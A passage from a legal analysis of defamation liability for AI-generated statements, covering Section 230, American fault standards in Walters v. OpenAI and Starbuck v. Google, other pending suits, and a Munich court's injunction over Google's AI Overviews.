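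The same mistake by a chatbot could have a different legal result. Every word in Google's snippet came from the source, and only the layout suggested an accusation. If a chatbot read that list and answered that O'Kroley had stood trial for indecency with a child, it would be stating the accusation outright, and the claim would originate with the chatbot.

Autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a search query, looks even more like a language model because it predicts text. But American courts have said less about it than about search results, and the resemblance is partly superficial. Autocomplete offers a few words to search for, based largely on other people's searches, whereas a language model can give an answer that need not match anything anyone has written.

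In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma says that immunity often survives when AI extracts quotations or snippets, but that chatbots also generate new text, which looks more like authored speech. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, described to Nolan a broader defence in which a model is treated as a content-neutral algorithm processing whatever users type. He finds this defence unpersuasive under the statute's wording because the company's own product generates the content.

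The claim that all output derives from other people's text is also too broad, because it would protect developers from liability for fabrications, which come from the same training. Baughman also notes Volokh's reply that people, too, write by rearranging words they have encountered. A narrower and more convincing claim is that a developer should have immunity when someone else supplied the accusation and the model only repeated it.

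### Applying the test

Truth already defeats a defamation claim by the man with the twenty-year-old theft conviction. Section 230 could still matter if he sued under a state's privacy law. The developer would have a good argument that Section 230 protects it, because the newspaper supplied the information and repeating it accurately adds nothing unlawful.

The doctor's case depends on what the chatbot does with the blog's accusation. *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) is one precedent that helps the developer. The operator of an email newsletter received a message accusing a lawyer of owning stolen art and sent it out with small edits. The Ninth Circuit held that choosing and lightly editing the message did not make the operator its creator. But it also held that information is "provided" by another only if a reasonable recipient would think the sender meant it for publication online. A public blog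 post probably passes that test, even though the blogger never sent it to the developer, but a private document that leaked into the training data might not.

*Chabot v. Frazier* (2025) is less helpful to developers. Chabot republished a news article about a Texas politician after learning that it contained errors and after the broadcaster had corrected its own version. A Texas appeals court refused to find him immune on the limited evidence before it. Goldman criticises the decision, noting that other courts have applied Section 230 to verbatim republication.

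| What the chatbot says about the doctor | What the system added | Closest cases | Prospect of immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It quotes the blog's accusation and links to the post | The choice of extract | *O'Kroley*, *Byrd* | Good |
| It recites the accusation word for word from its weights, without a link | Nothing, though the reader cannot see the source | *Batzel* for, *Chabot* against | Fair |
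| It restates the accusation in new words | Wording, but no new claim | The harmless edits in *Roommates.com* for, *Bouck* against | Uncertain |
| It repeats the accusation but omits the blog's statement that an inquiry had cleared the doctor | Part of the defamatory meaning | The deleted "not" in *Roommates.com* | Poor |
| It makes an accusation found in no source | The whole accusation | None in the developer's favour | Very poor |

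Chatbots usually paraphrase, so the uncertain row will probably cover many real disputes. A court that focuses on wording would deny immunity in these disputes because the model wrote the sentence. It could grant immunity if it looked instead at where the illegality came from, since the blog had already made the false claim. This second approach fits *Roommates.com* better, though *Bouck* suggests some judges will be suspicious of any generated text.

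A user may still be partly responsible for a fabricated claim. If someone tells a chatbot to write a fake news story about the doctor, the model is writing up an accusation that the user supplied. Goldman has suggested, in a paper that Brown cites, that courts may treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. Miers thinks it would be hard to justify liability where a user deliberately defeats reasonable safeguards. That argument is about fairness, however, and under the statute as written, a developer loses immunity if it is even partly responsible for the content. A user who asks an ordinary question, such as whether the doctor has ever been in trouble, supplies no accusation.

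### When the source is unknown

A forum has to show that someone else wrote an anonymous post, even if it cannot name the author. A developer would likewise need evidence that the accusation came from outside its own system, but it would not need to find the blogger who made it. Section 230 is a defence, so the defendant normally has to establish it, which Chabot failed to do.

Retrieval makes it easier to prove that a claim came from someone else. A log showing that the service fetched the blog post, together with an answer that closely follows the post, would be good evidence. If the answer came from the model's weights, the developer would have to search the training text, and that search can easily miss a paraphrased source. Even a matching page is not conclusive, because the model could have produced a common kind of accusation without that page. A developer that can find no source will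 probably fail to prove the defence, even if the model did learn the claim from someone else.

The problem is worse at the start of a lawsuit, when courts generally assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company alleges that Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. According to Baughman, Wolf River says the claim appeared nowhere else online and the pages the Overview cited did not contain it. (Baughman represents the activist Robby Starbuck in a separate defamation suit against Google.) If a court accepts such allegations, no other provider supplied the claim, so the immunity defence cannot succeed at that stage.

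Crowell & Moring advises companies to label AI output and to document their systems so they can show that an output derives from users' speech. But a developer that uses such records to prove it reproduced a newspaper's exact words may defeat a defamation claim while giving the newspaper evidence for a copyright claim, against which Section 230 is no defence.

### Who has invoked it

AI companies have seldom invoked Section 230 to defend their chatbots' output. OpenAI won *Walters* on other grounds. Google moved to dismiss Starbuck's suit on three grounds, none of them Section 230, according to the Delaware court's July 2026 opinion, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). A mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died. The company had not raised Section 230 by October 2025, according to Pete Furlong, a policy researcher who worked on the case against it and spoke to Nolan.

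In November 2025, OpenAI argued that Section 230 barred claims by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, according to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. This qualifies a statement in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* that nobody had "materially raised" the statute in a case about AI-generated text. But a pleading does not set a precedent until a court rules on it. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 12 other wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports.

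Plaintiffs now try to rebut the Section 230 defence in advance. Ashley St. Clair sued Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualised deepfakes of her, and her complaint says that whatever the Grok chatbot generates is "xAI's own creation", The Verge (2026) reports. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible for creating ChatGPT's answers, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI sought to have that suit dismissed by arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. It also relied on the First Amendment.

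That constitutional defence may help to explain the companies' reluctance. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that they want both protections and fear losing both in a test case if a court ruled that AI output is not speech. The two defences also conflict, because a company that calls an answer its own protected expression will find it harder to attribute the same answer to someone else. A newspaper can make both claims about readers' letters, since it expresses itself by selecting letters it did not write, but a developer whose model wrote the whole sentence cannot. In a second alert, Crowell & Moring warn that features which generate new content could lose both protections.

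In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described the application of Section 230 to generative AI's output as an issue of first impression, meaning that courts had yet to decide it. By early December, no reported ruling had settled it for chatbots. Appellate courts may be slow to answer because the Ninth Circuit ruled against immediate appeals in August, which gives a case time to settle or, like *Bouck*, to end on another ground. Cope (2026) criticises that ruling in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*.

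## When is a developer at fault for a false statement in American law?

If Section 230 does not protect a developer, the person suing it still has to prove defamation. Falsity is often easy to prove, and in *Starbuck*, Google did not contend that the statements were true. Fault is harder to prove because under American law it depends on what the defendant knew or how careful it was, and nobody at the developer had seen the statement before the user did.

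### Fault without an author

Public figures have to prove actual malice, meaning knowing or reckless falsehood, whereas private individuals usually have to prove only negligence. The required fault also depends on the subject of the statement, as Volokh explains in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy). On a public matter, a negligent company can be liable to a private individual for proven harm. On purely private matters, a state could in theory impose liability without fault, but almost all states require negligence for these too.

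Courts judge negligence objectively, by comparing the defendant with a reasonable publisher of ordinary skill and experience, so the claimant need not show that anyone knew of the false sentence. A claim against a newspaper can focus on how it handled one story, for example whether the reporter phoned the person accused, but a claimant suing over a chatbot's output has to challenge how the company built, tested and released the whole system. Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, accepts that lay judges and juries may therefore have to assess complicated claims about which designs were feasible, as they already do with drugs and cars.

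Actual malice depends on what someone believed, and the claimant must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. When the defendant is an organisation, Adams explained in *Starbuck*, the claimant must show that state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. When a chatbot generates an accusation, no such person has any belief about it. Developers do know that their models generate some falsehoods, but that knowledge is no more specific than a newspaper editor's knowledge that the next edition will contain some errors.

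The law professor RonNell Andersen Jones told Columbia Journalism Review that the fault rules presuppose "a real human speaker with a real human state of mind". Joseph Meadows, a defamation lawyer quoted in The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix*, suggests looking at what the developers knew, or should have known, when they designed the system. That approach suits negligence but seldom helps establish actual malice, because the design work usually ends long before the model generates the accusation.

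### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Frederick Riehl, a journalist for AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. He sat on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that he pasted parts of it into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly. He then gave it a link. ChatGPT responded that it could not access the internet, but after Riehl tried repeatedly, it generated a summary in which Mark Walters, identified as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, was accused of embezzlement. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody in it had accused him of anything. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the summary was false, and he never published it.

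Walters sued in June 2023. The Georgia court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 and gave no reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The parties then exchanged evidence, and OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Judge Tracie Cason granted it on 19 May 2025, on three independent grounds.

Cason's first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Georgia law requires a statement that readers could reasonably understand as describing "actual facts", and she held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge had a cutoff date, which fell before the foundation sued. OpenAI's terms of use warned of errors, and Riehl had seen the chatbot produce "flat-out fictional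 responses" before. Cason also found that he had not believed the accusation. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes Walters's earlier argument that research tools "are not works of fiction" and that a jury should decide how users understand them.

Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters called nobody to contradict him. His main argument was that OpenAI had been negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault, because anyone who ran a language model would be liable for its every mistake, however careful they had been. She also classed Walters as a public figure, at least on gun rights, since his radio programme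 drew an audience of 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment. He therefore had to prove actual malice, which he could not do because he had not even shown negligence.

Damages were the third ground. Walters conceded under questioning that the output had not harmed him and that he wanted no compensation for harm. Courts often presume harm from a false accusation of crime, but his concession rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages because Georgia law requires a claimant to ask for a correction or retraction first, and he had not asked. Because the accusation concerned a public matter, he would also have had to prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages.

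Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was so weak that the opinion offers only limited guidance. That seems right. Each ground for the ruling was enough by itself, so OpenAI would have won even if Cason had given its disclaimers no weight. A Georgia trial court's ruling also does not bind other courts.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI products generated about him between 14 August and 17 October that year. According to these outputs, several women had accused him of sexual assault, a court had convicted him of violating a restraining order, and he had shot a man in the leg. Some referred to an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck alleges that the cited sources were also invented, so the case concerns fabrication.

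He had contacted Google before the first of the 22 statements. In December 2023 he complained on X about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Adams refused on 24 July 2026. At this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed if the allegations are true. To support publication, Starbuck described two people who had approached him about accusations they got from Google's AI. He also cited an AI-generated figure that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected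 that he was relying on the output of a system he accused of constant falsehood. Adams answered that the figure could possibly be correct, and she said the same about an output that described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him. She held that his fears of an attack on his family were enough to allege damages, even under the law of Tennessee, where he lives and where courts do not presume harm.

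Chatbot statements of this kind are poor evidence. A model can invent a precise number of users, and the opinion does not establish that Google's system could consult usage records or its own design documents. The letters to the legal department are much better evidence if they identified the statements that Google's systems later generated. Adams had not seen the letters and assumed in Starbuck's favour that they might have identified those statements.

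Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams distinguished it because Cason had ruled after seeing the evidence, and because Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the accusation. She refused to consider Google's disclaimers without evidence of what they said and who had seen them, so their effect remains undecided. She also left open which people at Google are responsible for a chatbot's output. She did not rule on whether AI output can be defamatory at all, since Google had assumed for this motion that it can. Starbuck is not suing over Bard's statements linking him to a white supremacist, though *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, suggests that Google could be liable for them. Adams treated his complaints about those statements as possible evidence that Google knew of the problem.

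### The other lawsuits

In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh counted nine American suits over allegedly defamatory AI output by June 2026. Sergii Grybniak, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, brought the newest two, against Google and X. The table leaves out *Walters* and *Starbuck v. Google*.

| Lawsuit | What the output allegedly said | Kind of error | Latest reported stage |
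|---|---|---|---|
| *Battle v. Microsoft* (2023) | An aerospace educator had pleaded guilty to levying war against the United States | Merged two men with similar names | In arbitration, with the court case on hold |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* (2025) | Minnesota's attorney general was suing a solar company | Fabrication | Returned to state court |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025) | Starbuck took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Fabrication | Settled in August 2025 |
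| *Keene v. Google* (2025) | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | False claim credited to Wikipedia | Partly survived a motion to dismiss; amended in October 2026 |
| Murray's suit against Google (2026) | A Utah man faced accusations of sex crimes | Fabrication | Recently filed in May 2026 |
| Grybniak's suits against Google and X (2026) | A court had found fraud | Overstated a real source | Recently filed in June 2026 |

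Procedural disputes have delayed several of these cases. Microsoft persuaded the court to send Battle's case to arbitration, which is private and sets no precedent. Wolf River and Google spent months disputing which court should hear their case, until a federal judge returned it to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*.

The later claimants allege much of what Walters lacked. Wolf River says customers left after reading the false claim. Murray describes lost clients, cancelled contracts and a threat of bankruptcy, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*. James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says he told Google that its AI Overviews were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his complaint still lists false statements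 from May 2025 until at least late September 2026. His case is in federal court, where a complaint must be plausible, not just possible, so its partial survival in September may be more significant than Starbuck's.

People without a public profile may struggle to prove that anyone saw the accusation. Courts presume that somebody read an article in a newspaper with a normal circulation, but chatbot answers vary from user to user. A reply to Volokh's article, excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of a person who hears from a friend that a query produces a defamatory answer but does not know which neighbours or colleagues have seen it. This person would probably struggle to win meaningful compensation. The company's logs might show who saw the answer, but a claimant usually has to get past a motion to dismiss before the court will order the company to produce them.

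### Can a general warning defeat a specific accusation?

Defamation law has long allowed claims over statements that came with a warning. Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties* that a newspaper that reports that John Smith is a child molester cannot escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. The Restatement's repetition rule covers even people who say they do not believe the accusation they repeat. A chatbot's terms of use cannot work as a waiver either, because even if the user accepted them, the person falsely accused has not.

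A developer may be liable for defamation even if users know that its chatbot makes mistakes. Developers advertise accuracy while admitting some risk of error. Readers likewise regard a rumour as possibly wrong, yet repeating one can be defamatory. The opposing argument is that readers interpret words in context, and that anyone who uses a chatbot knows it makes mistakes. Michael Nepple, a lawyer at Thompson Coburn, told The Daily Record that it is "up to the person who receives the information to verify it". Volokh agrees that context can remove the factual meaning of a statement, as it does with parody, but developers do not sell their chatbots as fiction.

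The specific warnings support Cason's conclusion better than the general ones do. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not read the document he was asking about, and he had his own copy to check. A commentary for AEI, a Washington think tank, also attributes the result to the combination of "warnings and red flags". An employer who looks up a job applicant and receives a fluent paragraph about an embezzlement conviction has no such red flags, only the disclaimer that appears under every answer, true or false. Goldman observes that if this disclaimer were enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless.

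The general disclaimer may also become less persuasive as models improve. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk*, Volokh quotes the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. The chatbot in *Walters* could not search the web, but many current ones can, and they attach links to their answers, which makes it more reasonable to believe them. A Munich court took the opposite view of disclaimers from Cason and held Google liable for false AI Overviews, and Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

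### Careful on average

Cason treated OpenAI's general efforts to reduce errors as evidence that it had not been negligent towards Walters. That reasoning is sound but incomplete. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, and no known method removes every false statement. A chatbot that gave a billion answers a day and defamed someone in one answer per million would defame people a thousand times a day. No one could tell from that number alone whether the developer was careless.

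But a low average error rate is weak evidence of how accurate a model is about a particular person. If Kalai and colleagues are right about why models hallucinate, errors concentrate on people who seldom appear in the training text. A developer could halve its model's overall error rate while the model still generated false biographies of obscure doctors. Similarly, a newspaper can be negligent about one story even if its fact-checking is otherwise excellent.

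Comparing a developer with its industry also has a weakness. Goldman notes that OpenAI is so dominant that it practically sets the standard by which a court judges it, while smaller companies may struggle to keep up. A whole industry can also be careless. Walters had no expert to testify that this one was, so his failure to prove OpenAI's precautions inadequate does not establish that they were adequate. A better-prepared claimant could identify a specific omission, such as failing to stop a chatbot from accusing named people of crimes without a source, and produce evidence that a check was affordable.

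American courts sometimes describe negligence as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the size of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Before anyone complains, the chance that a model will defame a particular doctor is tiny, and the developer doesn't know what to look for. Once the doctor reports a false answer, the chance of a repeat is much higher, and the developer knows which claim to block. A developer that then did nothing could be negligent even if its model had the best average accuracy in the industry.

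### What changes after a complaint

Volokh goes further and argues that notice can supply actual malice. In his example, a chatbot generated a false account of a federal prosecution of a man, R.R., with fabricated newspaper quotations. If R.R. tells the company, someone there can search for the quotations and the court record, find nothing, and add the accusation to a list that software checks before an answer reaches the user. If the company does not do this fairly promptly, it continues to communicate a statement that someone there now knows is false, or at least probably false, though no one knew this when the model first generated it.

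Volokh supports this with *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), in which the Supreme Court held that "purposeful avoidance of the truth" could establish actual malice. The newspaper had access to tapes that might have cleared the claimant, but nobody there listened to them. Volokh also compares the company to a bookshop, which can be liable after a complaint even though no bookseller wrote the book. He concludes that it should not matter that nobody at the AI company wrote the statement. He would require only reasonable steps, because a filter will sometimes miss a reworded accusation or block a harmless sentence. A company that took those steps would avoid liability for knowing falsehood even if the accusation occasionally reappeared.

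*Starbuck* exposes some gaps in the argument. The people responsible for the publication must themselves have actual malice, and a letter to the legal department may never reach an engineer who can change anything. Adams thought the legal department might include those people, but she left that to be settled on the evidence. The content of the notice also matters, since a letter about a false claim of assault does not obviously put a company on notice that its model will later invent a shooting. Nor is a denial proof. The newspaper in *Harte-Hanks* could have played tapes, which is more than a bare assertion of innocence.

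Even so, claimants' most promising answer to *Walters* is that the developer had been told about the false statements. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's guide for plaintiffs, recommends documenting repeated outputs, prior notice and the company's failure to correct them. Starbuck, Keene and Grybniak all allege that false statements continued after they complained.

The argument is strongest for fabrications, because a company can easily check whether a quotation or a prosecution exists. It is much weaker when a model accurately repeats someone else's accusation. If the doctor complains that a blog's bribery story is false, the company can confirm in seconds that the blog published it, but that doesn't settle whether the doctor took bribes. Volokh is inclined to think the company should not have to investigate when a model accurately reports a credible source's allegation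 and the subject disputes it. But an anonymous blog may not count as a credible source, so this exception might not cover the doctor's case.

### Repeating a source accurately

Existing law has a few defences for people who repeat accusations. The fair report privilege covers accurate accounts of allegations made in government proceedings. Some courts also recognise a neutral reportage privilege, which protects accurate, disinterested reports of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure, even if the reporter doubts the charges. Other courts reject it. The wire-service defence lets a newspaper republish a story from a reputable agency such as the Associated Press if it has no reason to doubt the story.

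None of these defences helps the developer much with the bribery accusation. The blog is not a government proceeding, a prominent organisation or a reputable news agency, and the doctor may not be a public figure. If the accusation had instead come from a prosecutor's court filing, a chatbot that reported it accurately would have a good claim to the fair report privilege, unless a court decided that only human reporters can use it.

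Grybniak's suits show how easily a summary can lose that protection. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had accused him of securities fraud and of selling crypto tokens without registering them. A federal court ruled against him on registration but found that the fraud allegations needed a trial, and he settled without admitting anything. Grok's answer attributed a finding of fraud to both the regulator and "a federal court ruling". According to Volokh, the first attribution appears to be true and the second appears to be wrong. Saying that the regulator had alleged fraud would probably have been a fair report. The privilege does not cover reporting a court finding that was never made, even though the model was working from real documents and invented very little.

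The wire-service defence raises a similar problem of proof. In The Daily Record, media lawyer Bernard Rhodes doubts that journalists could use it when they copy from a chatbot, because everyone knows that chatbots make errors. A developer whose chatbot fetches and quotes an agency story is in a better position, because the source is reputable and the developer's logs can identify the story. An answer generated from the model's weights would be much harder to trace to the agency.

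This defence also ends when the publisher has reason to doubt the story. If an agency corrects a report after a developer has trained on it, a developer that receives the correction and neither retrains the model nor blocks the claim can no longer say it had no reason to doubt the report.

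## Why did a Munich court treat AI answers as Google's own words?

American claimants have to show that an AI company was at fault, which is hard when nobody at the company knew of the statement. In Germany, a person whose reputation suffers from a false statement can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to stop making it, whether or not they were careless. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued such an order against Google over its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). It held that the overviews were Google's own statements, so Google could not rely on the lenient rules for search engines or on the EU's exemption for hosts. The order does not award damages, which generally require fault under German law.

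### The German rules for search

German law calls a person whom a court can order to stop an infringement a *Störer*, or interferer. A direct interferer causes the harm itself, while an indirect interferer willingly contributes to harm that someone else causes. A search engine that only helps users find other people's pages is an indirect interferer. It becomes a direct one if it adopts the content of those pages, meaning that a sensible average user would think it had visibly taken responsibility for that content. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has told judges to be cautious about finding that a company has done this.

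Google relied on two Federal Court decisions. In the first, a 2013 case about autocomplete, the court held that Google was in principle responsible for its suggestions because its own program had processed users' queries and formed the combinations of words. But Google only had to prevent what it reasonably could, so its duty normally began only when it learned of a possible infringement.

The second decision, from 2018, concerned ordinary search results and was more lenient. The Federal Court reasoned that people can't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check pages would threaten their existence. A search engine operator also has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so it can't investigate what they wrote. It therefore has to act only after a specific complaint about an infringement that is obvious at first glance. This is easier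 on the operator than distributor liability, since a false accusation is seldom obvious to someone who doesn't know the facts.

### The overviews and the complaint

One claimant was a publishing house with 12 imprints, which sells its publications through the online shop Verlagshaus24. The other was its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the shop's name with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested that word to people who typed the shop's name.

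The AI Overview began with "yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It described customers who had unknowingly taken out paid subscriptions and a company that kept changing its name so people could not trace it. It then advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A second search six days later produced a different text, with a new claim about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls.

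Google's system seems to have merged the publishers with an unrelated business with a similar name. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about that business, but the warning did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter on 2 February, also by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used to resubmit the complaint. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Different overviews later appeared that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

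Google argued that this change had removed any risk of repetition. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty for breach and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would generate the same claims again. Most chatbot companies would face the same difficulty, since a model that generates each answer afresh can repeat a claim after it has disappeared.

### Why the court attributed the text to Google

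Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), a comment on the University of Oxford's law blog, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, divides that theory into three grounds: the wording was Google's own, the claims appeared in no source, and there was no one else to sue.

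The court began with the wording and structure of the AI answers, which included a "yes" to a question, accusations sorted under headings and advice to readers on what to do. A list of links has none of these, and the linked pages did not organise the material in this way either. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court therefore held Google responsible for the results.

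The court put more weight on the fabricated claims. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other business or accused them of frequently changing their names. It added that a system that only displayed search results would hardly have listed the law firm's article first, because the article was about someone else.

Finally, the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious infringements, nobody would have to stop a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. Volokh makes the same argument against Section 230 immunity for fabrications.

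The court also explained why the Federal Court's reasons for protecting search engines did not apply. It found that people can use the internet without AI Overviews because links already help them navigate the mass of data. But people can also search without autocomplete, and the Federal Court still required notice in that case, which weakens the argument. The Munich judges distinguished that case more convincingly by pointing out that autocomplete suggests a question, whereas an overview gives an answer.

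They argued more convincingly that Google could check its overview against the pages it had used, without contacting anyone, while a search engine can't easily find out whether a stranger's web page is true. That check would have shown that the law firm's article did not mention the publishers. Google told the court that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but it offered no evidence.

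### "Users can check the links"

Google argued that it had not visibly taken responsibility for the content, because sensible users see the links, understand that an overview summarises other people's pages and know not to trust AI blindly.

The court replied that the overviews went beyond the linked pages, so the links could not show that the content was someone else's. It also held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with more research. Under the same rule in German press law, a newspaper can be liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overviews were also complete statements, and nothing in them indicated that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every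 link to check it.

The court found no warning in the text of the overviews, although users could click three dots to open a box with information about the source. It did not hold that warnings can never matter, so a company that displayed a prominent warning could argue that its case was different. The company would still have to explain why a general warning should count for more than a correction printed inside the newspaper.

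### Does Google have to wait for a complaint?

The court classified Google as a direct interferer, which suggests publisher liability, where Google would be responsible for an overview before anyone complained. But the judges also wrote that one might consider requiring Google to check an overview only after a complaint. They left the question open because the publishers had complained twice.

The court rejected the rule that Google need act only on obvious infringements. After a complaint, Google must compare the AI overview with its sources, even if the error is not apparent at first glance. At a minimum, then, the judgment imposes a stricter duty than the rule for search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of two rulings, suggests that this duty to check may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an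 overview is.

The court dealt briefly with the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, finding that Google could not use it because the company was not acting only as a host. This fits the exemption's wording, since no user had asked Google to store these accusations.

The refusal probably made no difference to the result. The court noted that Article 6 allows judges to order a service to end or prevent an infringement, so even a host that qualifies for the exemption can face an injunction. The exemption would matter much more in a claim for damages.

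### What the publishers won and lost

The injunction prohibits eight claims about the parent company and seven about its subsidiary, as they appeared in the overviews. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court declined to limit the order to Germany.

German courts treat facts and opinions differently, so the court classified each claim as one or the other. It classed the statement that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even if it is unreasonable. Google still lost on this point, mainly because the opinion rested on the false connection with the other business. Although the court treated the AI answers as Google's own words, it gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

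Google had to show that damaging statements of fact were true. It pointed to customer reviews that complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court replied that reviews by unknown users on a rating site do not prove that the complaints are true, and that Google had not shown that a person or its AI had checked them. In the United States, a claimant generally has to prove that a statement is false, so when neither side can prove its case, the claimant may win in Germany but lose in the United States.

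Two of the publishers' requests failed. One concerned the overview's claim that linked the publishers with a debt-collection agency. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. The other concerned a statement that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court held that neither overview contained this statement and that readers had at most inferred it. That finding is puzzling because the first overview, as LG München I reproduces it, ends by warning about a well-known scam that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts.

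### Would a faithful summary also be Google's statement?

Two of the three grounds depend on the accusations being fabricated. If the accusations had appeared on a linked page, the overview would have had a source, and the publishers could have sued that page's author. Only the argument about Google's own wording and structure would remain.

One passage in the judgment suggests that this argument might be enough. Some of the prohibited claims, such as that the shop did not unlock digital content customers had paid for, may have come from customer reviews. The court held that Google had adopted these claims by using them to formulate its own statements, which did not appear word for word in the reviews.

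If other courts followed this passage, the doctor whom a blog falsely accuses of taking bribes would have a strong claim against a search company whose AI paraphrased the accusation. The company would have to show that he took bribes, and the blog post would not be enough evidence. If the AI quoted the blog and linked to it, the company could argue that it had only displayed a search result and didn't have to act until it was notified of an obvious infringement. Companies would then have a reason to quote sources instead of summarising them, which would increase their risk of copyright claims.

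But the passage only weakly supports such a broad rule. The court was discussing a text that mixed these complaints with fabrications, and its main reason for being stricter with Google does not apply to a faithful summary. Comparing the summary with the blog would only show Google that they matched. Checking whether the doctor took bribes would mean investigating a stranger's accusation, which the Federal Court said search engines can't be expected to do. A higher court could reasonably require notice for faithful summaries while holding companies directly responsible for fabrications.

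The man with the twenty-year-old theft conviction would gain little from the judgment either way, because German law generally requires people to tolerate true statements of fact, even damaging ones.

The reasoning also depends on the system having used retrieval. When a chatbot answers from its weights alone, the company has no list of pages to compare the answer with, so complaints would be harder to check. But a court could attribute the answer to the company more easily, because the user would see no other source on the screen.

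Google both developed the AI and ran the service, so the court did not have to decide which of these roles made it responsible. The court called Google a "provider" in the sense of the EU's AI Act, and relied on Google's offering the AI to users and controlling its algorithms. When one company licenses a model to another, one may control the algorithms while the other offers the AI to users. A developer that only releases a model's weights does not display answers to anyone, so the judgment offers little basis for suing it. According to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, the operators of a language model in a separate Munich copyright case about song lyrics were liable for its outputs because they controlled those outputs, at least when users' prompts were simple.

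### How other German courts have ruled

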